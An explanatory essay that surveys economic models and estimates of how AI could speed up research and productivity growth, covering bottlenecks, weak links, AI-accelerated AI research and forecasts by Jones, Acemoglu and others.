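Faster discovery would probably raise economic growth, but by less than one might expect from the increase in research effort. New ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, and some research steps take just as long no matter how much thinking AI does. Economists who have quantified these two effects get results ranging from a slight acceleration over fifty years to growth without limit, mainly because they make different assumptions about how quickly machines can take over the remaining steps.

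### Ideas get harder to find

Economists often describe the production of new ideas with the equation

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × A^φ

where A is the existing stock of ideas (measured by the productivity it makes possible), R is research effort and q is a constant. λ is 1 if twice the effort produces ideas twice as fast, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. φ is positive if old discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if people find the easy ideas first. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

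growth rate = q × R^λ × A^(φ−1)

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimated that US research productivity, the growth that a given amount of research produces, halves about every 13 years. The US therefore has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) takes a λ of 1 and a φ of −2 from that study. Growth is then proportional to R/A³, so when productivity doubles, the same percentage growth requires eight times as much research. If productivity grows by about 1.8 percent a year, research productivity halves every 13 years.

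If AI suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, and effort then went back to doubling every 13 years, growth would jump to 18 percent a year. But the easy ideas would run out quickly, and growth would gradually return to its earlier rate. Productivity would end up about 2.15 times (the cube root of 10) as high as it would have been otherwise. If effort instead rose tenfold every decade, growth would take longer to pick up but would settle at 7.7 percent a year, a third of the growth rate of research effort.

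| Years after the change | Annual growth after a single tenfold jump | Annual growth if effort rises tenfold every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.8% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 7.7% |

The economists define transformative AI as AI that at least triples productivity growth. The single jump in effort would keep growth at or above that threshold for less than six years. If effort instead kept rising tenfold every decade, growth would reach the threshold after about nine years and stay above it for as long as the increases continued.

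Human research effort can't grow that fast for long, because the number of people limits it. The number of AI researchers depends on the number of computer chips and how efficiently models use them, and both can grow much faster than the population. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs suggest in *Transformative AI and Firms* that with transformative AI the rising cost of ideas "may no longer be a concern". In this equation, that is true only while AI research effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

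### The slowest steps in research

The table above assumes that AI can do every part of research. If it can't, the parts it can't do become bottlenecks. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, its steps have to happen one after another, and none can replace another. If AI makes 90 weeks of the work instantaneous, the project still takes 10 weeks, so it goes ten times faster at most. If AI makes 50 weeks of it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast. The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

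speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster AI does it.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI works 10 times faster | AI works instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

When AI does only half the work, making it infinitely fast helps little more than making it ten times faster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking will be the last bottleneck, even if AI does 99 percent of the work. By the same arithmetic, the remaining 1 percent would still allow progress to be up to a hundred times faster.

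Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a fuller model in which a laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it among many tasks. Machines already do some of them. He takes the machines' share of research spending to be about a third, because official statistics put labour's share at around two-thirds. The strength of bottlenecks depends on a parameter θ. At his central value of −1, the rate of progress depends on a harmonic average of the output of all the tasks, which gives most weight to the weakest. The table shows the largest possible initial increase in the rate of progress if AI became infinitely productive at the tasks listed. (The 50 percent row applies his formula to a case he does not report.)

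| Tasks at which AI is infinitely productive | Maximum increase in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines do now | 2.25 times |
| That, plus 25% of researchers' tasks | 4 times |
| That, plus 50% of researchers' tasks | 9 times |
| That, plus 90% of researchers' tasks | 225 times |

The last figure is much higher than the tenfold limit in the simple example. If AI takes over 90 percent of researchers' tasks and all of the machines' tasks, the remaining tasks used to take a fifteenth of the budget. Progress is 15 times faster because the other tasks no longer hold it up. The laboratory can also spend 15 times as much on the remaining tasks, which makes progress another 15 times faster, for a combined speedup of 225 times.

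The second factor of 15 applies only where spending more money speeds up the work. Hiring more technicians won't let a laboratory learn in four months whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years. In fields where such waiting is the main obstacle, the limit is closer to 15 than to 225.

These increases are also only initial. If φ is −2, the long-run level of productivity rises with the cube root of research effectiveness, so a permanent 225-fold rise in effectiveness would eventually make productivity only about six times as high as it would otherwise have been.

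The results depend heavily on θ. If θ were −1/2, meaning that bottlenecks were weaker, the maximum would rise from 225 to 3,375. Jones's main evidence for −1 is an earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about −1. That study measured the effects of differences in ability among people on a team, so it may not be a good guide to the effects of improving machines. He also offers an example from his own work. Inverting a large matrix for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economists' progress in understanding the economy has not sped up nearly as much.

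In this model, the share of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Jones asks what AI would need to make progress ten times faster. If it can take over only half of researchers' tasks, no level of ability is enough. If it can take over 60 percent, machines must become about 100 times as productive as they are now, but at 80 percent, about 10 times is enough. Productivity here means output for a given cost, so an AI system that does competent work at a tenth of the price counts the same as one that does ten times as much work at the old price.

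This supports the idea that AI can speed up discovery without surpassing the best humans, but the model leaves out the strongest reason to doubt it. Jones assumes for simplicity that human researchers are equally productive at every task, so no step in the model requires an exceptional person. If choosing a promising question does require one, it will be among the last bottlenecks, and AI would need exceptional judgment to remove it.

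A tenfold acceleration is also a very demanding standard. Jones points out that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's level, compared with about 15 times at 1.8 percent.

### Weak links in the wider economy

Even if AI removed the bottlenecks in one field of research, others would remain in the rest of the economy. Much cheaper solar cells don't make it faster to build a house or care for an elderly patient. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", because the slowest tasks hold back progress within each area of research, and the areas that advance most slowly hold back productivity across the economy.

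Chad Jones calls these obstacles "weak links" in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Journal of Economic Perspectives, 2026). People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desktops as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. The journal's managing editor writes on the blog Conversable Economist that those inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at 2 percent.

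Jones expects AI to accelerate growth eventually, but only once it has automated the vast majority of weak links. He and Christopher Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some of the economy's tasks and nothing else changed:

output multiple = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of national income now spent on those tasks, and σ measures how easily one kind of task can replace another. If σ is 0, different kinds of task can't replace one another at all, and if it is 1 or above, no task is essential.

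| σ | Infinitely productive software (2% of income) | Infinitely productive cognitive labour (a third of income) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% more output | 19% more output |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which gives the 19 percent gain that Chad Jones reports in his article. But that figure is low because it assumes nothing else changes. If AI did all cognitive work, many of the people who do it now would take other jobs. If their efforts raised the output of all the remaining tasks by half, total output would rise by 79 percent. That assumption is optimistic, since office workers can't instantly become electricians or nurses, but assuming they would do no other work is equally extreme.

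These are single gains in the level of output. To see what happens to growth over time, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which better machines lead to more output, which pays for more research, which improves the machines further. The outcome depends mainly on how fast machines improve compared with people:

- If machines everywhere improve as they have in US private business since 1950 (3.6 percentage points a year faster than people), growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth.
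- If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry (9.5 points a year faster), growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

No real economy can have infinite income, so the second result means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

The difference between the two cases comes from the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It is the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1 percent. Research spending grows in line with total output, so it grows as fast as income per person (g) and population (n) combined. In the long run, therefore,

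g = Φ × (g + n), or g = Φn / (1 − Φ)

In the private business case Φ is 0.95, so with population growth of 1 percent a year, economic growth would very slowly approach 19 percent. If Φ were 0.8, it would approach only 4 percent. If Φ is 1 or above, as in the computer case, where it is about 2, growth has no steady rate and explodes. A small error in the 0.95 figure could therefore completely change the model's long-run prediction, although growth over the next few decades would still be slow.

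The historical figures behind the simulation are also rough. No official statistics show which tasks machines took over each year, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate this, which they call a "heroic measurement".

Some critics think the model is far too cautious. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario Chad Jones presented in a talk. The higher figure reflects an expectation that automation will come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that researchers can aim their work at the weak links and that the model leaves out AI improving itself.

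Coey's first objection is a good one. In the simulation, new ideas raise machine productivity by the same percentage at every task. But real companies have a strong reason to work on whatever is holding them back, because improvements there are worth most. Focusing there would weaken the bottlenecks, though it would not remove those that nobody knows how to fix. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

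Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

### Amodei's five limits

Amodei accepts that bottlenecks matter. He compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, where hiring more pilots doesn't help much if there are no more planes. His essay lists five things that could limit what even a "country of geniuses" can do:

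- **The speed of the outside world.** Experiments take time, and many have to happen in sequence.
- **Lack of data.** Particle physicists, for example, need more results from accelerators.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people and computers can now.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments are hard to change. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears have greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power and supersonic flight.
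- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

He expects intelligence to overcome most of these limits over time, except the laws of physics. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. Physicists might build a bigger accelerator sooner. AI might help redesign clinical trials, or improve the underlying science enough to make some unnecessary. In terms of Amdahl's law, he expects the share of work that AI can speed up to keep rising.

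He also envisions AI in biology as a "virtual biologist" rather than the data-analysis tool people commonly imagine. It would design experiments, run them through robots or human assistants, and invent new ways to measure things. This is close to the broad automation of research tasks that Benjamin Jones's model requires, so the two agree about what would be needed. They differ more on how likely it is. Jones thinks even superintelligence may bring only modest acceleration where experiments make up a large share of the work, as in drug development.

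In *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of Amodei's essay but expected slower progress, because he thinks human imperfections and existing laws and institutions will be harder to overcome. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* made the opposite criticism, asking how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid most of the bottlenecks.

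Both could be partly right, because AI could greatly increase the number of discoveries without making any one of them arrive very quickly. Suppose a new drug takes four years of laboratory work, seven years of clinical trials and one year of regulatory review. If AI did the laboratory work instantly, the drug would arrive after eight years instead of twelve, only 1.5 times as fast. Suppose also that one in ten drugs that enter trials works. If AI could choose candidates so well that five in ten worked, the same number of trials would yield five times as many useful drugs a year, although each would still take eight years.

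The benefit would still have to reach people. Doctors have to learn to use a new treatment, and health systems have to pay for it. Factories took decades to make good use of steam and electricity after they were invented. AI could shorten this delay by doing some of the work of adoption, but Cowen's point applies especially here, because a company or government can decline to change no matter how good the advice is.

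### AI research that speeds up AI research

AI research might escape some of these limits. Its experiments run on computers, need no patients, and don't require a regulator to approve each result. It also produces better AI, which can then do more of the research, so each advance could speed up the next.

There is now some evidence of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

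The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that summarises scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less specialised for such tests than other companies' models.

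METR's tentative guess is that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI would have sped up research by a factor of about 1.7. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It says much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

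Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which found it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed an early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

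### Does computing power limit the loop?

If each improvement in AI made the next one come sooner, progress could become extremely fast. Suppose one advance takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on. Any number of such advances would fit within two years. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's results, in which the acceleration compounds, would lead to superintelligence within a year.

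Whether acceleration compounds depends on how quickly AI research gets harder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses this as a rate of return, the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Suppose the return is 2. When total research doubles, each AI researcher needs only a quarter of the computing power, so the same computers can run four times as many. Doubling total research again requires twice as much work, but with four times as many researchers it takes half as long. If the return is only one-half, the same computers can run just 1.4 times as many researchers, so the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long and progress slows.

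The same paper argues that AI researchers' efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If they need less computing power to run but can't take on new kinds of work, people become the bottleneck. If they become more capable but no more efficient, a fixed supply of computing power can run only a fixed number of them, and a fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth when ideas are getting harder to find.

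*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies other possible limits. AI may lack the "taste" to choose good research directions, or there may not be enough data or computing power to train better models. Experiments may be the most serious limit, because AI companies often use a large part of their computing power to test ideas. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but the company can't test more than before, most of the extra ideas will have to wait.

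How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments. They might learn more from each test, predict which ideas are not worth testing, or find ways to try ideas on smaller models. METR's evidence moderately supports the view that the loop can continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists as a central conclusion that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) But METR's conclusion covers only about the next year, and an approximately twofold speed-up is too small to reveal a bottleneck that would limit it to fivefold or tenfold.

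Faster AI research would not automatically speed up the economy. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, even unlimited free software would raise output by only about 1 or 2 percent. Faster AI research would matter much more if it soon produced systems that could run a laboratory, manage a supply chain or repair a building's wiring. These could remove weak links that better software leaves in place.

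## Could AI transform the economy by doing ordinary work?

AI could transform the economy by doing ordinary work if it could do most kinds of work and companies could keep adding AI workers. If it only makes some existing tasks cheaper, the economy gets a one-off gain, which most estimates put well below the threshold for transformative AI. In both cases, the effect depends more on the range of work AI can do and how much the AI costs than on whether it is smarter than the best humans.

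Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 article for Epoch AI that research contributes less to economic growth than people assume, and ordinary labour much more. They also expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's job.

### How much growth comes from research?

Erdil and Barnett start with labour productivity, or output per hour of work. According to RAND, a US research institute, it can grow because the quality of labour improves, workers have more equipment (capital deepening), or total factor productivity (TFP) rises. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022, and TFP growth accounted for about 0.8 percentage points of that.

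The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that research and development (R&D) paid for by private firms added about 0.2 points a year. Fieldhouse and Mertens attributed a quarter of TFP growth to public R&D in a 2023 study, which adds another 0.2 points. So

R&D's share of labour productivity growth = (0.2 + 0.2) / 1.9 ≈ 20 percent

More capital per worker accounts for about half of the growth. Much of the rest comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

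One percent more labour raises US output by about 0.6 percent. Erdil and Barnett think one percent more R&D raises it only about a fifth as much, or 0.12 percent.

The 20 percent figure leaves out the investment that inventions encourage. In a standard growth model, higher TFP makes new equipment more profitable, so firms buy more of it. If output rises by 0.6 percent for each extra 1 percent of labour, 0.4 points of TFP growth eventually add 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67 points, to labour productivity growth. R&D's share would then be about 35 percent.

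Erdil and Barnett concede that the data may also understate R&D's value. Much of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it, so firms may spend too little on research for their spending to reflect its value. Returns to parallel research may also fall quickly as researchers duplicate one another's work, which would give firms little reason to spend more even if research as a whole were very valuable. Erdil and Barnett still doubt that R&D explains most TFP growth, because TFP varies between places and periods for many other reasons. Even if R&D caused all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume, one percent more R&D spending would raise output by about 0.3 percent, half as much as one percent more labour would.

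But the US spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour, so doubling the whole workforce takes about 20 times as many AI workers as doubling the R&D workforce. The table shows how much output would eventually rise if AI workers as productive as the average human all did one kind of work. It assumes that no equipment is added and that R&D needs only researchers, which favours R&D.

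| AI workers added, relative to the human workforce | All do ordinary work | All do R&D (0.12 percent per extra 1 percent) | All do R&D (0.3 percent per extra 1 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 100% | 52% | 44% | 149% |
| 1,000% | 322% | 89% | 391% |

The first AI workers would add more in R&D than in ordinary work, whether the figure is Erdil and Barnett's 0.12 or 0.3. Very large numbers of AI workers would add much more in ordinary work if the figure is 0.12, but not if it is 0.3. Their concession about the wider benefits of R&D therefore weakens their argument more than they suggest.

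Erdil and Barnett's argument is stronger as a prediction of what companies will do. A firm that automates its accounting can keep much of the saving, at least at first, while most of the benefit of an invention usually goes to others. Companies may therefore use AI mainly for ordinary work, even where research would be worth more to society. Erdil and Barnett accept that AI used only for R&D would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth if it could automate R&D completely.

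### Would ordinary jobs go first?

Erdil and Barnett point out that research involves much more than reasoning. They reviewed a US government list of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that only six, such as writing articles and applying for grants, need reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks is in that group. The other four include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They got similar results when they had the AI model GPT-4.5 classify tasks in 12 research occupations.

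An AI that could do all of a medical scientist's job would have to manage long projects, work with colleagues and handle laboratory equipment. Erdil and Barnett expect that AI with those skills would already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

This prediction has had mixed results so far. AI has solved famous research problems in mathematics, while the economist Noah Smith notes on his blog Noahpinion that there are slightly more long-distance truckers than a decade ago. Mathematics is unusual because it needs no laboratory, so medical research may still follow the pattern Erdil and Barnett expect. But AI can also speed up research by doing some of a scientist's tasks long before it can do all of them.

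AI research could be another exception, because AI that improves itself might advance quickly without first spreading through the economy. Erdil and Barnett think this rapid self-improvement would be about as likely as not if it needed only researchers' effort. But they calculate that if progress is also limited by experiments, and thinking can replace experiments only as easily as machines replace workers in US manufacturing, the acceleration would stop before AI became ten times as efficient. They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of how easily thinking can replace experiments in AI research.

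### Workers that companies can build

A new human worker takes about two decades to raise and educate, but a company can add AI workers by buying more computer chips to run them. AI workers could therefore change the economy through their numbers even if each were no better than an ordinary employee.

A common formula for a country's output shows why this matters:

output = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Here K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is TFP. If investors double K but the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 32 percent, because each worker can use only so many machines. If AI can do everything workers do, investors can double L as well as K, and output doubles.

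The November 2025 Windows on Theory blog post *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* applies the formula to the US labour force of about 160 million. With no extra machines or buildings, 10 million AI workers would raise output by about 4 percent, 50 million by about 18 percent, and 160 million by about 50 percent.

The sooner an AI worker pays for itself, the faster the number of AI workers could grow. Suppose one costs $100,000, including its share of a data centre, and earns $50,000 a year after running costs. If the owner reinvests all of those earnings, they pay for a second AI worker in two years. A human population growing by 1 percent a year takes 70 years to double. But AI workers' earnings would fall if something they needed and couldn't produce, such as land, permits or human help, became scarce.

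This kind of growth might not count as transformative under the economists' definition, which is based on TFP. *AI and the Economy* (2026) distinguishes AI that adds to the capital stock from AI that raises TFP. If statisticians count AI workers as capital, a vast increase in their number could hardly change TFP but raise output per person so much that most people would say the economy had been transformed.

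### Could growth become explosive?

In spring 2023, economist Matt Clancy and Epoch researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated in *The Great Inflection* what would happen if AI could do most or all human tasks. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, for at least ten years. At 20 percent a year, income per person would rise sixfold in a decade, a gain that takes about 90 years at the usual 2 percent. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth, given such AI, at 65 percent, and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

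Besiroglu's argument depends on increasing returns. If an economy doubles its workers and equipment, it can duplicate every factory and double its output. But it also has twice as many people looking for new ideas, and everyone can use a new idea at once, so output more than doubles. For much of history, he argues, larger populations produced more ideas, which raised output and supported still larger populations. Human reproduction limits how fast this loop runs, but AI could remove that limit because a richer economy can build more AI workers.

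Clancy replies that machines have been taking over human work for more than a century without speeding up growth. He describes a simple model in which an invention requires many tasks, all of them essential. Each year machines take over 1 percent of the tasks, and the people who did them move to the rest. But inventing also gets harder each year, so each task needs 1 percent more labour. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2 percent. Growth becomes explosive only if automation gets much faster or machines can do every task.

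Besiroglu expects much faster automation. Earlier machines each replaced a small part of production and required expensive changes to everything around them, but a general AI could take over many tasks at once. He thinks output could rise ten- to a hundredfold even if AI could never do a quarter of all tasks. The size of the gain depends on how much those remaining tasks limit total output. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, AI that was infinitely productive at three-quarters of the economy's tasks would raise output only 1.8-fold if tasks were poor substitutes for one another (a σ of 0.3). If every displaced worker moved successfully into the remaining tasks, the increase would be about sevenfold.

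Clancy's main objection is that there will be "a billion little bottlenecks", none of them decisive alone. These include slow experiments and regulation, which Amodei also lists. An AI may also have to learn some jobs as slowly as a human apprentice because nobody has written down what they involve. Customers may want a human teacher or musician. Some extra intelligence will go into contests that create little value, such as advertising wars between rival products. Industries without these bottlenecks may improve enormously, but their products will become cheap and make up a smaller share of the economy.

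Besiroglu answers that companies could run many experiments at once or replace some with simulations, and that the potential profits would put great pressure on governments to change the rules. By the end, he suggests that any probability from 25 to 75 percent is reasonable.

Both accept that AI able to do everything could make growth explosive, so they disagree mainly about how quickly it would take over the last difficult tasks. Clancy has the better historical evidence. But no earlier technology could do most kinds of human work, so that evidence is less useful for predicting the effects of a technology that can.

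### The cautious calculation

Economists who forecast AI's effects over the next decade often use a much simpler formula, based on a result called Hulten's theorem:

gain in TFP = share of costs affected × saving on those costs

Suppose AI halves the cost of tasks worth 30 percent of output. The gain is 0.30 × 0.50, or about 15 percent. Spread over ten years, that adds 1.4 percent a year to growth. The extra growth then stops unless AI makes more tasks cheaper.

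If TFP normally grows by 1 percent a year, transformative AI has to add at least 2 percentage points a year. Over ten years, the extra growth would raise TFP by 22 percent, so AI would have to halve the cost of tasks worth 44 percent of output. It would have to produce savings of similar size in the next decade to keep growth at that rate.

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, made the best-known estimate of this kind:

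1. AI could help with or take over tasks worth about 20 percent of US output.
2. Using AI would be profitable for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks.
3. AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by 27 percent, the average from an experiment on writing (40 percent) and a study of customer service (14 percent). Labour is only about half of total costs, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent.
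4. The gain in TFP is therefore 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66 percent in ten years.

Acemoglu lowered this to 0.53 percent because some tasks, such as diagnosing a patient, depend heavily on context and are harder for AI to learn.

The estimate relies on evidence from an earlier stage of AI. The writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, and Acemoglu took the 23 percent from a study of computer vision and applied it to all kinds of AI because he had no better source. He also left out any revolution in science, which he considered unlikely within ten years. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) argues that the estimate would be misleading if large gains arrived in years 10 to 15.

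Acemoglu's assumed saving has held up better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent in most workplace experiments and 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies. Acemoglu noted that only a larger share of affected tasks would change his result much.

He has partly updated his view. According to a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), he acknowledged in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived sooner than he expected, but said businesses were still slow to adopt them. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay translated by the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), he expected AI to be able to fully take over less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years. He told Fortune (2026) that larger gains would come from AI that lets workers do things they couldn't do before.

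### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula but estimated that AI could affect 40 percent of the economy, rather than 20 percent. The estimate is higher mainly because Arnon counted any task of which AI could do at least half, while Acemoglu's cutoff was 90 percent. Arnon also assumed that AI would be worth using for only about a quarter of these tasks at first. He projected that AI would raise TFP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

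*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimated a gain of about 20 percent over ten years by multiplying the 19.9 percent of tasks that AI could do by a productivity boost of 175 percent and labour's 57 percent share of costs. The calculation should have used the cost saving instead of the productivity boost. Someone who becomes 175 percent more productive does the same work in 36 percent of the time, which saves 64 percent. With that figure, the gain is about 7 percent, and if firms find AI worthwhile for only 23 percent of the tasks, it is less than 2 percent.

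In November 2025, Anthropic used 100,000 conversations with its AI model Claude to estimate how much AI could raise productivity. Claude estimated how long each task took with AI and how long it would have taken without it. By these estimates, AI typically cut the time by about 80 percent. Anthropic calculated that if every US business adopted the models of that time within ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year and total factor productivity by an extra 1.1. The calculation left out the time people spent checking or correcting the work afterwards. Controlled trials have usually found much smaller savings.

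In January 2026, Anthropic adjusted for tasks at which Claude failed, which reduced the estimated gain in labour productivity growth to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points. The Decoder reports that the estimate fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 points when Anthropic also accounted for bottleneck tasks. More capable models have come out since then, so the failure rates are probably too high for current AI.

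Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, projected gains separately for 65 US industries and found that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, February 2026) also expects productivity to grow faster as AI spreads, but the bank BMO reports that the office assumes a gain of only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

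| Estimate | Extra growth over about ten years (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.06 (TFP) |
| Arnon, 2025 | 0.2 at its peak (TFP) |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.1 (TFP), 1.8 (labour productivity) |
| Anthropic, January 2026, allowing for failures | 1.0–1.2 (labour productivity) |
| CBO, 2026 | 0.1 (TFP) |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | up to 0.9 (TFP) |

Even the highest of these would only about double TFP growth, but that would still matter a great deal. The economist Chad Syverson calculates in an August 2026 paper for EIG that raising annual productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent would make GDP per person 7 percent higher after a decade.

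These estimates mostly concern AI that makes existing tasks cheaper. They give good reason to doubt that AI like that of 2024 or 2025 would transform the economy within ten years. They are much less informative about AI systems that can do most jobs and grow in number with investment, because the share of affected tasks is an assumed input to the formula.

### Gains without greater intelligence

Some researchers doubt that intelligence far above the human level would be very useful. The AI researcher François Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, which brings little benefit once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trained people may already predict elections about as well as the randomness of events allows.

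Smith takes this possibility seriously in his 2026 post, but he gives three ways AI could greatly raise productivity even if it never became much more intelligent than an individual human. One is the copying described above, which he compares to discovering how to manufacture more land in any city.

AI could also capture know-how that firms have but can't write down. The mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines are so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith argues that no single person knows how Zeiss does it, because the knowledge consists of many small tricks spread among its employees. Chinese refiners of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, have built up such tricks over four decades. A rival could put cameras and sensors throughout its own plant, use AI to compare what workers do, and quickly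 test small changes.

Using AI for ordinary work could matter a lot, since small improvements supplied much of the progress in oil refining and rayon. It could also help weaker firms catch up with the best. But Smith offers no example of a company that has used AI this way on a large scale. AI may take only a second to suggest a new way to polish a mirror, but someone still has to polish the mirror and measure it.

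Smith's third possibility is that AI could use patterns too complex for people to understand, which he calls "cloud laws". Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that would explain human communication, with little success. Language models now write fluently, although nobody can fully explain how. Smith wonders whether economies, plasmas or turbulent air might have similar patterns. If they do, AI could help people control systems that no scientist can explain. If they are chaotic instead, more data and computing power may help very little.

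### How capable would AI need to be?

AI can raise productivity even when it is worse than the best workers. In the customer service study that Acemoglu used, an AI assistant helped staff resolve problems 14 percent faster on average. Most of the gain came from less skilled employees, and the top fifth of staff did not improve.

| Route | Ability needed, compared with the best humans |
|---|---|
| Making existing tasks cheaper | Below |
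| Adding AI workers in most ordinary jobs | Below: about the level of a competent employee, but across many jobs |
| Explosive growth through nearly complete automation | Below for most tasks, but equal for any essential task that only exceptional people can do |
| Capturing firms' know-how | Below in general judgment, but above in handling large amounts of data |
| Using patterns too complex for people | Above in finding those patterns, but not necessarily in anything else |

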